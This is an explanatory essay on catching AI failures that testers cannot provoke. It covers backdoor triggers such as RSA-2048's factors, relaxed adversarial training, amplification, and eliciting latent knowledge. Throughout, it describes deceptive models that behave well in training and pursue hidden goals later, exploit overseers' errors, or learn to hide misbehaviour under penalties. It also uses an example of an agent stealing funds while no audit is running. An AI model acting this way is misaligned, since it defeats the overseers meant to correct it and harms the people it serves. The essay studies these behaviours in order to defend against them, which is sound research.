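# Finding failure inputs an overseer cannot generate, and testing whether it can

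## The overseer, the model and the inputs nobody can write down

Developers of large AI models test a model by writing inputs, running the model on them and judging the outputs. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, worry that a model may behave well on every input its testers can write but badly on one they can't write because it contains something nobody has yet, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. They ask whether someone who can't produce such an input could still work out that the model would fail on it.

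The overseer is the person, AI system or combination of both that judges whether a model behaves acceptably. The standard is deliberately low. Behaviour is unacceptable only if it is bad enough that it must never occur, such as deceiving the people the model works for. Honest mistakes, useless answers and refusals to answer are all acceptable. A model can always meet this standard by doing nothing of interest, so it is at least conceivable that a useful model could meet it on every possible input. A failure input is one on which the model falls below the standard.

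### Average-case and worst-case performance

Machine learning usually improves a model's average score over its training data. That is the right goal for a translation tool, because one bad sentence in ten thousand does little harm. Worst-case performance is how the model behaves on the input it handles worst, and it matters when one failure could do irreversible damage.

Good average performance is limited evidence about the worst case. Suppose a model fails at random, with the same unknown probability on every input, and passes *n* tests in a row. Suppose also that before testing, the testers considered every value of *p*, the chance of acceptable behaviour on one input, equally likely. After the tests, their belief about *p* has density (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ. Averaging over that belief, the chance that *m* further inputs in deployment all pass is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at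 least one failure is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a million clean tests, that chance is about 1 per cent over ten thousand uses and one half over a million. If it takes *d* failures to do the damage, the risk falls to roughly the *d*-th power of the chance of at least one failure.

All of this assumes that the test and deployment inputs come from the same source and that the model cannot tell them apart. A model that behaves differently on some recognisable kind of input breaks this assumption. If that kind never came up in testing, even a trillion tests without a failure give no information about how the model behaves on it.

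A model could end up like that in two main ways. Training rewards behaviour, so it may leave a model with a goal that matches the intended one only on the training data. In a new situation, the model would then skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The more troubling possibility is that a model has information about its own training and behaves well during it so that training does not change its goal, then acts on that goal later. Penalising bad behaviour in the training score is sensible, but it does not rule out either case because the score covers only the training inputs.

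### Malign and benign failures

A guarantee against every kind of error is too much to ask, so researchers who study worst cases mostly do not seek one. They separate benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model handles something unfamiliar badly. A malign failure is one where the model competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. If it misreads an invoice in a strange format and sends the wrong sum, the failure is benign, however expensive. If it notices that nobody is auditing the accounts this week and starts moving money somewhere it controls, the failure is malign.

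Benign failures can still be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough, and removing all of them is probably impossible. There is an argument that malign failures, which unlike benign ones push steadily against people's interests, are easier to rule out. Pursuing a bad end competently takes skill, and training builds skill only in the parts of a model that do something on the training data. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore be running in some form during training, even if the bad conduct never shows. This seems a fair reason to look inside models, since an overseer able to read that machinery would have something to find. But it falls well short of a guarantee, because the tools may not show every failure in a form the overseer understands.

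The distinction between the two kinds is also not always clear. A system might predict what a person wants and then search every available strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is an ordinary mistake, but the search turns it into strong optimization for the wrong outcome. One proposed remedy is to train models to accept correction (corrigibility) rather than to bring about whatever outcome they calculate to be best. Whether that would make the distinction clearer is still speculative.

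### Adversarial training and where it stops

The most direct way to improve a model's worst-case behaviour is to look for the inputs that cause it. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person, a program or another AI model) searches for failure inputs, the overseer confirms that the model's behaviour on them is unacceptable, and the developers train the model on those inputs. They repeat this until the adversary finds no more, and then hope that none remain.

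Testing may not find all the failures before deployment, even with much more searching. As a toy model, suppose the *N*th failure turns up only after 2ᴺ seconds of searching. A day of searching finds sixteen failures and a year finds twenty-four. Multiplying the search effort by a thousand adds about ten more. Deployment exposes the model to far more inputs, and stranger ones, than any test programme, so it will turn up failures that the testers didn't reach.

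Formal verification would replace the search with a mathematical proof that no failure input exists. Proving anything about a large neural network is extremely hard, and the proof also requires an exact definition of failure, which nobody can yet write for something like deception. A complete list of inputs, each marked as safe, would also show that no failure input exists, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the inputs.

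More computing power eases these difficulties at least a little. With some inputs it makes no practical difference.

### Conditions easier to check than to produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that the company RSA published as part of a factoring challenge. Nobody has published the primes. A model could behave well unless its input contains them, which would make their presence the trigger for its hidden behaviour. The trigger can be checked with one multiplication, but an overseer would have to factor RSA-2048 to write it into a test prompt, so adversarial training will never include it. The model might still encounter the trigger in deployment if somebody publishes the factors and its input includes news articles that contain them.

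A smaller number from the same challenge shows how much easier it is to check factors than to find them. Weis (2026) used the AI model Claude to find the two 135-digit factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number, and printed them in *RSA-896*. Anyone can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A computer can check all the digits in an instant.

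The obstacle to testing holds only if the model does the whole multiplication, either in its own working or with a calculator. A model that compared just the last three digits would respond to any pair of numbers whose product ends in the right three digits, and a tester could write thousands of those.

RSA-2048 is one example of a large family of triggers. In each case, the trigger is a condition α, and checking whether α holds for a given input *x* is much easier than producing an *x* for which it holds. A future date can be such a trigger. A model that learned from web text has some sense of when the text was written, so "the year is 2030" can serve as a sign that training is over. An ordinary test would catch a model that relied only on a typed date, because anyone can type 2030 at the top of a prompt. A model is harder to test if it judges the date by everything else in the input, such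 as officeholders, prices, software versions and events people mention in passing. A tester in 2026 would have to invent all of that consistently, without knowing which detail would reveal the forgery.

A proof of an open conjecture is another input that nobody can write down, but it may not exist, because the conjecture may be false. A text containing the factors of RSA-2048 is known to exist, because mathematicians can show that a number has factors without finding them. A rule that penalizes the model only after the adversary shows that a failure input exists would therefore work for RSA-2048 but not for the conjecture.

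### Inputs that have since become writable

The usual example of such a theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's model. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

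In this episode, checking the proof was easier than producing it. Lean's checker is a small program that applies basic logical axioms one step at a time. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of it exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two separate tools checked whether the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. But the *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, expects that understanding the proof will be arduous for people.

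A tester can now show a model a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Lean version is inconveniently long. At ten tokens a line (a token is the word fragment that language models read), it would come to 170 million tokens. A shorter text may follow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are working through a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The model would also need a way to tell a real proof from a fake. Without a proof checker, it would be no better able to judge the proof than the experts who read Alpöge's short prose outline and, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, could make no sense of it.

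RSA-2048 has not been factored so far. The public record is an 896-bit number, which Weis factored in September 2026. It was the second record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers RSA-2048 beyond the reach of non-quantum computers. Difficulty grows much faster than length. With the general number field sieve, the best published method for numbers of this size, the work of factoring *N* grows roughly as exp(1.923 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). The exponent is about 56.7 for an 896-bit number and 81.0 for a 2048-bit one, which makes RSA-2048 some 35 billion times harder. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

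New mathematics could suddenly eliminate that gap, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast factoring method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that the Anthropic paper at the centre of the alarm did not concern RSA. Still, after a year like 2026, it would be rash to assume that any particular open problem will never be solved.

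This movement helps testers less than it might seem to. When Alpöge published his proof, testers gained a new input, but so did every user of every deployed model. A model with that trigger would have become testable and dangerous on the same day. Whoever makes such a discovery can run the test privately before publishing, but other testers have to wait until the input is public. Factoring RSA-2048 also wouldn't make every trigger of this kind testable, because a trigger can use a longer number.

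### Describing a failure and trusting the description

Instead of waiting, the overseer can describe the input. "Any text containing the factors of RSA-2048" is a clear description, which researchers call a pseudo-input, and an overseer who had it could ask what the model would do with such a text. Finding that description is hard because nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour indicates that the factors matter. The overseer has to learn this from the model's internals, which consist of billions of numbers and may belong to a system more capable than any human inspector.

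Two proposals aim to make the overseer strong enough. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to many AI assistants, often copies of the model under inspection, and combines their answers. Together they form an amplified overseer, which could examine far more of a model than the person could alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case. This is meant to let a judge who could never have found the right answer recognise it once the dispute has narrowed to a point small enough to check.

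Suppose an amplified overseer reports that a model would turn on its users if it ever saw the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody knows the factors, so nobody can check the report by running the model on them. If the overseer instead reports no such trigger, the model may be safe, or the overseer may be too weak to find the trigger. Establishing that an overseer can describe failures of this kind therefore takes evidence beyond its own reports. Testers can get some of that evidence by training a hidden failure into a model, so that they know the right answer in advance. It is much harder to establish how far success on planted failures carries over to failures that arose unintentionally in training, where testers have no known answer to check against.

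## Relaxed adversarial training and its use of descriptions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed changing adversarial training so that the adversary could submit a description of possible inputs, called a pseudo-input, instead of a finished text. The overseer would then judge how the model would behave on any input that fit the description. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) turned the proposal into a set of formulas for training a model. The term "relaxed" comes from mathematics, where relaxing a search problem means accepting a wider range of answers, which makes an answer easier to find.

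### Ways to make the adversary's job easier

Developers can help the adversary without changing its task by giving it AI assistants, or interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internals) that point to places where the model might fail. This should turn up more of the rare failures whose inputs the adversary can write, but it doesn't let the adversary write down the factors of RSA-2048.

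Developers could also change the model's input. If the model received only a short form of task-relevant facts instead of raw web pages, a tester could fill in the form for any year, including 2030. But the model would lose the pages' other details, some of which it may need to do its job well.

Another possibility is to widen what counts as a win for the adversary. It might win by getting the model to reason in a way that looks likely to lead to harm under other conditions, even if the model does nothing wrong in the test. For example, a bill-paying agent would fail if it worked out what it could steal in a week without an audit, even if it then paid every bill correctly. The adversary might also change the model's internal activity directly instead of going through its input. But an adversary that could change this activity without limit could make any model misbehave, including a good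 one. Descriptions carry the same risk, and a simpler case from formal verification shows why.

### Short proofs and false alarms

Computer scientists use the word "certificate" for a proof that no failure input exists. A complete list of inputs, each marked as safe, would be a certificate, but it would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries for prompts of 100 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Giving the adversary more freedom can make the certificate shorter, even though the proof then has to rule out more attacks. If the larger set of attacks includes every real input, a proof that no attack in the set works also covers the real inputs. The larger set may be so regular that a few lines of arithmetic are enough to rule out all of it.

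Suppose a tiny network receives a number *x* between 0 and 1, copies it to two internal units *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* − *b*. An output above 0.5 counts as a failure. The output is always 0, so the network is safe. If an adversary can choose *a* and *b* separately, each between 0 and 1, the largest output it can reach is 1 − 0 = 1. Finding this maximum takes one subtraction, with no need to check the infinitely many values of *x*. But 1 is above 0.5, so the safe network fails the test, even though no real input produces *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The developers can fix this by retraining the network to output 0.4*a* − 0.4*b*. The adversary can then reach only 0.4, and the same subtraction proves the network safe.

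Verification methods differ in which impossible attacks they allow. In a proof from logical axioms, the adversary may use any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. In a sum-of-squares proof, a technique from optimization, the adversary may use a table of averages that passes certain consistency tests, even if no real distribution of inputs would produce it. Giving the adversary more freedom can shorten the proof, but it also causes false alarms, so developers have to train a model with enough margin to avoid them.

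Written descriptions extend this idea to cases where nobody has a formula for failure. The overseer must then judge behaviour on an input that is only described, which is harder than recognising unacceptable behaviour when it happens. Finding no failures supports a statistical conclusion, not a proof. Each of the overseer's judgements is also slow, and a worst-case guarantee might take vastly more of them than training did, with the ratio growing as the model's environment gets more complex.

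The best answer to this worry is that the resources needed for checking depend on how demanding the standard is. If nearly every model is close to one that meets the standard, and the useful skill uses almost all of the model's capacity, checking might add little to the resources needed for training. "Never do anything catastrophic" could be an undemanding standard, since a random network meets it by producing gibberish. We can still only hope that this holds for large, capable models.

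### Which descriptions the adversary may use

Hubinger starts from two conditions that Christiano set on pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to avoid unacceptable behavior on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty. The adversary must also be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. These conditions are hard to satisfy together because a richer language of descriptions gives the adversary more ways to express a real failure, but also more ways to wrongly reject a good model.

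The description "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048" meets the first condition. Whether a text fits it depends only on the text, so a good model can handle every such text harmlessly, perhaps by remarking on the factors and continuing its task. The description is also short, so an adversary that had found the trigger inside a model could easily express it.

The description "an input that makes the model do harm" breaks the first condition. It includes the harm, so every model behaves unacceptably on such an input by definition. Training against that verdict is useless because no change to the model could improve the verdict. Hubinger's example of a description to exclude is a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone.

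Other cases are harder to sort, such as "A message that convinces the model that impostors have replaced its users", which mentions the model's reaction but no harm. A sensible model might never be convinced. The description would then fit no message, and it is unclear what verdict the overseer should give.

### Turning a description into a penalty

*M* is the model and Amp(*M*) is the amplified overseer, which in the simplest case is a person who can ask *M* questions. A pseudo-input is a condition α, and α(*x*) is true if the text *x* meets it.

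The adversary, Adv(*M*), is the amplified overseer's answer to the question of which pseudo-input is particularly likely to make *M* recommend an unacceptable action. The checker, C(*M*, α), is the amplified overseer's verdict on whether *M* would behave unacceptably on an input that fits α. It is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first version of the penalty combines them:

penalty = C(*M*, Adv(*M*))

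For a model with the RSA trigger, a good adversary would output the description "a text containing the factors of RSA-2048", the checker would return 1, and training would change *M* to reduce the penalty, all without anyone having to factor the number.

This version works only if someone excludes the unfair descriptions, and it is hard to decide which descriptions are unfair. It also penalizes the model equally for every failure, whether half the users will send the text or nobody ever will.

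Hubinger's revision replaces the yes-or-no verdict with two probabilities:

penalty = the largest value, over all α, of P(α(*x*)) × P(*M* behaves unacceptably on *x*, given α(*x*))

Here *x* is an input drawn at random from those the model will receive in deployment. The first factor is the chance that *x* contains the trigger, and the second is the chance that the model fails if *x* does. The amplified overseer estimates both, and the adversary looks for the α that maximizes their product.

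A particular network's response to a particular text is already settled, so it may seem odd to give it a probability. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer to price a ticket instead. The ticket pays a dollar if the trigger appears and the model fails, and its price is refunded if the trigger doesn't appear. If the overseer expects to break even at 50 cents, it assigns a probability of one half to the model failing given the trigger.

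Suppose a trigger has a 2 per cent chance of appearing and causes a failure half the time. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Now add a second trigger of the same size that never appears together with the first. The true chance of failure doubles to 2 per cent, but the penalty stays at 1 per cent because the formula keeps only the largest product. Broader descriptions close the gap:

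| Description | Chance it fits an input | Chance of failure if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first trigger | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| The second trigger | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Either trigger | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Any input at all | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| An input on which the model fails | 2% | 100% | 2% |

Each product is the chance that an input both fits the description and makes the model fail. That can't exceed the total chance of failure, so with correct probabilities the penalty is a lower bound on the risk. The bound is exact only if the best description covers all the failures, though it may cover harmless inputs too. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave this condition, correcting Hubinger's stricter one that some description must cover the failures and nothing else.

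A lower bound is still useful for training. Once developers train away the first trigger, the second gives the largest product and becomes the next target. But developers who treat a small penalty as a measure of the remaining risk can underestimate that risk. If a thousand non-overlapping triggers each contribute 0.001 per cent, and no description covers more than one of them, the penalty is 0.001 per cent but the total risk is 1 per cent.

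The row for "any input at all" is a problem for the whole scheme because an overseer with perfect probabilities could state the chance of failure directly and would have no use for descriptions. Descriptions help an imperfect overseer, whose estimate depends on how the question is put. It might guess that a model will fail one time in a million if it is only asked how often the model will fail. A question about texts containing the factors of RSA-2048 gives it a reason to look at what the model does with large numbers, and it may then revise that estimate.

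With an imperfect overseer, however, the penalty may no longer be a lower bound. An adversary that searches a million descriptions for the highest product will tend to find ones where the overseer has overestimated the danger. A good model will then be penalized for the overseer's mistakes, a false alarm similar to the one in the tiny network.

The revised formula removes the need to ban "an input that makes the model do harm". The second factor is still 1 for every model, but the first is now the chance that such an input turns up, which is close to zero for a good model. The formula can also handle triggers that may not exist, such as a proof of an open conjecture. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, gives a small example. A function has *N* possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that none of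 them triggers it and a 50% chance that exactly one does, and computing which case holds is too hard. A reasonable estimate of the chance that a random input triggers the function is 1/(2*N*), even though the true figure is either 0 or 1/*N*.

For very rare triggers, the penalty can be tiny even when the model is likely to fail during deployment. If one deployment input in a billion contained the factors of RSA-2048 and the model always failed on them, the penalty would be one billionth. Yet a model that handled a billion inputs a day would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing on the first day. To account for this, Hubinger offers a variant in which the first factor in the penalty is the chance that at least one input in the whole deployment fits the description.

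### Where the difficulty goes

Christiano considered a good adversary the most fundamental thing missing from his proposal. Hubinger points out that the revised version moves much of that difficulty to the probability estimate. The adversary may now submit "an input on which *M* behaves unacceptably", which is a legitimate description but doesn't help the overseer. The overseer has to work out alone whatever the description leaves out, including what such an input would look like and how often one will turn up.

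Hubinger gives two reasons to keep an adversary anyway. Developers can restrict it to descriptions whose structure makes them easy for the overseer to check. They can also train it separately, rewarding it for descriptions that raise the overseer's estimate of the second factor. The reward makes sense only with the restriction, because the unhelpful description above always gets the maximum score on the second factor.

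He also sketches an adversary that only proves theorems. Each theorem has the form "if α is true, then there is an input on which *M* behaves unacceptably", and the adversary gets more reward for assumptions that the overseer finds probable. For the RSA trigger, the assumption could be that RSA-2048 has two prime factors, which is certain. If the trigger is a proof of an open conjecture, the assumption would be that a proof exists. Because this adversary is exposed to so little of the world, it has less chance to learn complex deception. But proving theorems about a large network brings back the problems of formal verification, including the need for an exact definition of unacceptable behaviour. Such a theorem would also show only that a failure input exists, not how likely anyone is to send it.

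The two probabilities call for different evidence. A researcher at ARC argues that training has heavily optimized a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, so samples of the model's good behaviour deserve little trust. Nothing has optimized the outside world in that way, so developers can safely learn from samples how often people ask for homework help. This makes the first probability easy to estimate for everyday inputs.

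It is much harder for the factors of RSA-2048, which have appeared in no sample. The overseer has to forecast whether anyone will factor the number and publish the result, and whether the model will see it. The model may be better than the overseer at such forecasts. ARC raises the possibility that a deceptive model would pick a cryptographic puzzle because it expects someone to solve it. An overseer who thought the puzzle hopeless would put the first factor in the penalty near zero. The penalty would then be near zero too, even if the overseer understood perfectly what the model would do on seeing the solution.

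### Knowing that the search is complete

A sufficiently well-informed adversary might find every way the model could fail, but the developers would have no strong reason to believe that it had. They need such a reason when they decide whether to deploy, and interpretability tools don't provide one because they may miss failures too.

This objection is very hard to answer for the first version of the penalty, where a model passes if the adversary comes up with nothing. It is easier to answer for the revised version, where the overseer has to state a probability. Hubinger wants the overseer to start out highly uncertain and stay so until it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a failure. If the overseer starts with a 10 per cent chance of failure for a model it can't read, the penalty stays at 10 per cent even after a long search finds nothing wrong.

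The drawback is that a safe model also fails if nobody can read it. Developers would have to find a model that is useful, safe and readable enough for the overseer to verify its safety, and Hubinger regards this as the most critical requirement of the approach.

People also have to judge behaviour in situations they can barely imagine. A commenter on Hubinger's post suspects that this is too hard to do before deployment, even with powerful assistants. He suggests that acceptable behaviour should include responding properly to feedback as it arrives. The overseer could then check for that one general disposition instead of judging behaviour in every future situation. It would still need to know whether some trigger switches the disposition off.

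### Proposing a trigger and recognising one

Another comment on Hubinger's post points out that the adversary has a harder task than the model. The adversary has to propose the trigger out of all the conditions anyone could describe, while the model only has to recognise it when it appears. If the adversary can use descriptions, it doesn't have to factor RSA-2048, but it still has to think of a trigger that involves RSA-2048.

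A model that fails only when it detects a particular trigger must already contain some representation of that trigger. An adversary that can read the model can therefore look for this representation instead of having to propose the trigger itself. This may be extremely hard in a large network, but it is more promising than guessing.

The reply doesn't work for a model that has no such plan yet. Hubinger uses the term suboptimality alignment for models that behave well only because they haven't thought for long enough or don't know enough about their situation. Suppose a bill-paying agent has never considered theft but would start stealing after reading a certain accounting manual. It has no stored trigger to find, so the overseer would have to work out what the model would conclude from a text the model has never seen. Other AI systems could make the problem worse by searching for texts that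 would make the model misbehave. The commenter asked two questions that remain unsettled: whether suboptimality alignment covers every case in which the model hasn't already done the proposing, and how much trouble these cases cause for relaxed adversarial training.

### Training against the penalty

Training can reduce a penalty on detectable misbehaviour either by making the model behave better or by making its misbehaviour harder to detect. One commenter on Hubinger's post calls this an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimize for it. In the second case, the developers would have been better off leaving the model alone, because the failure remains and the overseer can no longer see it.

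Hubinger answers that the signal only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when it isn't yet trying to hide anything. Training may still accidentally exploit errors in the overseer's judgement, but he considers this an ordinary overfitting problem and thinks it is solvable. He hoped to use the signal to enforce an easily verified condition that rules out deception, such as myopia, which roughly means that the model cares only about its current task and not about later consequences.

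This seems right, but it depends heavily on timing. If a model becomes deceptive between two inspections, the developers again face a model that is trying to fool them. Honest errors can also do more damage than the word "overfitting" suggests. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with a hidden failure, and the overseer catches nine in ten of those and never raises a false alarm. If the developers discard every flagged model and start again, about 1.1 per cent of the models that pass have a hidden failure, always one the overseer can't see. Training against the overseer's verdict could easily do worse, because it keeps adjusting a flagged model until the flag disappears.

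For this reason, a careful developer who finds a potentially catastrophic failure might treat it as a near miss and rework the whole project. Training the failure away makes sense only if the developer is very confident in the tools that found it. The ARC researcher's plan also ends with training a model against an estimate of its own risk, so it needs an estimator that stays accurate during that training.

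### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The inputs a model meets in deployment depend partly on the model. A comment on Hubinger's post points out that this could make training cycle. Suppose a model fails on a certain kind of message, and the only likely source of such messages is other copies of the model. The adversary proposes the message, and training removes the model's tendency to write it. The message is now unlikely to appear, so the first factor drops and the adversary moves on to something else. The penalty then no longer prevents the tendency from returning. The cycle might continue indefinitely, or training might settle into a strange state.

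External triggers mostly avoid the problem. For example, whether somebody factors RSA-2048 depends little on how developers trained a particular model, unless that model does the factoring.

The commenter suggests several ways to avoid this circularity. The overseer could estimate which inputs the model would receive if the developers stopped training and deployed it immediately. That removes the circularity but requires reasoning about a deployment that won't happen, and he is unsure how much harder that is than ordinary prediction. Counting everything from now on as deployment, including the rest of training, might have a similar effect. The overseer could also examine the proposed descriptions themselves, since if it assigns a high probability to a bizarre trigger, it expects a bizarre world after deployment.

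According to the same comment, Hubinger had come to prefer a version that drops pseudo-inputs and inspects the model directly for a property such as myopia. This version removes the need to forecast inputs, but it also removes the adversary's descriptions, so it depends entirely on how well the overseer can interpret the model.

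## What an amplified overseer must know about the model it inspects

An overseer cannot find the RSA-2048 trigger from the model's ordinary outputs alone. Supporters of amplification hope to give the overseer the missing knowledge by building it partly from the model.

### Building the overseer from the model

A person and the model *M* together form the amplified overseer, Amp(*M*). Developers can train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*)'s answers, give the person the improved *M*, and repeat. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed this procedure, called iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. With perfect imitation and unlimited training, *M* would answer like a huge tree of people who consult other people. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

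*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues briefly that such an overseer would know enough. A condition can serve as *M*'s trigger only if *M* can test for it, so the overseer can ignore all other conditions. Since the overseer includes *M*, it should know about every condition *M* can test for.

The last step is the weak one because the overseer, despite having access to *M*, gets at *M*'s knowledge by asking questions. The parts of a network that recognise a pattern may have little connection to the parts that put answers into words, much as people can recognise a face they couldn't describe. A model with a hidden goal also has a reason to give false answers, and a million copies of it may all give the same one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, notes that asking the model what it thinks is still the most common approach, although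 nobody has a sure way to recover what a model knows.

### Epistemic dominance

Christiano tried to define when an overseer is better informed than a computation *C*, such as a neural network together with the training that produced it. The definition needs a way to determine what each believes. He treats the overseer's answers as its beliefs, but allows any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to *C*, including methods that ignore what *C* says. For example, if a program outputs 1 for 7,919 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, it is reasonable to say that the program believes 7,919 is prime.

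We can't require the overseer's beliefs to be closer to the truth on every question, because learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. Suppose a die shows 2. Someone who learns that it shows less than 4 will raise their probability for a 1 from one sixth to one third.

Christiano instead asks whom a third party would trust. Let E be the expectations of a person deciding whether to rely on the overseer, E₁ the overseer's expectations and E₂ the model's. The overseer epistemically dominates the model, from that person's point of view, if

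E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every sufficiently simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the person learns about what the overseer and the model believe, the overseer's estimate remains their best guess.

Suppose *M* designs a computer, and *X* is 1 if the design has a flaw that would let an attacker take control and 0 otherwise. The overseer puts the chance of a flaw at 1 per cent. But *M*'s internal plans include later steps that work only if the flaw exists, so it is reasonable to say that *M* believes in the flaw with near certainty. A person who learned both facts might put the chance at 90 per cent. The left side of the equation is then 0.9 and the right side is 0.01, so dominance fails, and *M* could exploit a flaw that the overseer has missed.

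A method of building overseers is ascription universal if, for every computation *C*, the overseer it produces for *C* dominates *C*. The overseer may study *C* closely, but it should need only slightly more computing power than *C*, or oversight would become impractical.

Some computations look manageable. If *C* reasons from a few axioms, the overseer can check how well the axioms explain the data and then follow the same deductions. An atom-by-atom simulation of a room containing two people is harder, because the overseer has to translate facts about atoms into facts about the people. Christiano hoped that finding the translation would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He worried most about computations that work but are opaque, and thought that none of his practical proposals was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

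Christiano acknowledged that the definition has gaps. It doesn't specify which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. One critic argued that behaviour alone doesn't determine what an imperfectly rational system believes, so the interpreter has to make assumptions about its irrationality. Dominance also depends on who is judging, and a poorly informed judge may trust a weak overseer. A person who rightly trusts the overseer against a typical computation may also be wrong to trust it against one picked from billions. Training picks from a vast number of possible networks, so Christiano would require the overseer to dominate the whole training process, including the selection.

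Hubinger thinks oversight needs less than full dominance, since the overseer only has to be trustworthy on questions relevant to its job. But those are mostly questions about *M*'s own internals, so Hubinger's critical requirement is that Amp(*M*) know more about *M* than *M* does. Amp(*M*) can meet this requirement without understanding every detail of *M*. For example, someone who fits a straight line to a thousand data points couldn't have chosen its slope by hand, but the line probably contains no knowledge that they lack.

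### Informed oversight

An overseer can be more intelligent than the model and still fail to dominate it. The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A takes an action *y* and receives a reward B(*y*), which is B's estimate of the action's real value, U(*y*). A does best by pursuing real value unless it has knowledge that lets it predict errors in B's estimate, in which case it can get more reward by exploiting them.

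Plagiarism is a simple example. B asks A for an original picture, and A copies an obscure painting. A knows which painting it copied, but B might have to search through every picture ever made to find it. B could therefore accept the copy as original even if B is a better artist and critic than A.

One attempted solution in *informed oversight* is to show the overseer how the model arrived at its action, so that the overseer can use all the information the model had. But the overseer then has to understand the model's computation, which for a neural network consists of billions of numerical operations.

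### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model could be trained to translate those operations into answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any proposed series of actions. Some plans lead to a reassuring picture only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering.

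The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to judge. Two different kinds of reporter would get perfect scores: a direct translator, which translates the information in the predictor's internals into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Their answers match throughout training and differ only when something happens that a person would miss. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats them.

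An overseer searching for triggers faces the same problem. Suppose developers train a reporter on triggers that people can check and then ask it about the factors of RSA-2048. It might answer that nothing is wrong, as a person who had watched the model would.

Amplification could help people label harder cases by making them better informed, but an amplified overseer could still know less than the model if both use similar amounts of computation. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to this approach even when they assume that the AI assistants are honest and as helpful as possible. Gradient descent, the process that adjusts a network's weights during training, may acquire knowledge with much less computation than any process that has to explain each step to people. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far less computation than training one that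 can also explain why.

They also consider searching directly for the set of beliefs that would let people make the best predictions. Those beliefs might include no concept of a diamond or a robber, so people who adopted them couldn't use them to say whether the diamond was safe. This is called ontology mismatch. People might still learn to translate such a model by studying it, perhaps in a few years, but the authors had no general account of how to recognise a correct translation.

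These are worst-case arguments, so a counterexample only has to be possible. *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that ARC had found a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of, but leaves open whether such cases would arise in practice.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version. They call an agent honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. In their setting, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that doesn't favor any particular agent among those that perform optimally in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator rather than an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently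 capable agent simulates the evaluator.

The first result rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by inspecting their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools for feedback. But they assume that people and the agent share concepts, which removes ontology mismatch from the problem. Together, these results make it hard to defend an overseer that relies on questions alone.

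### When the overseer contains the suspect

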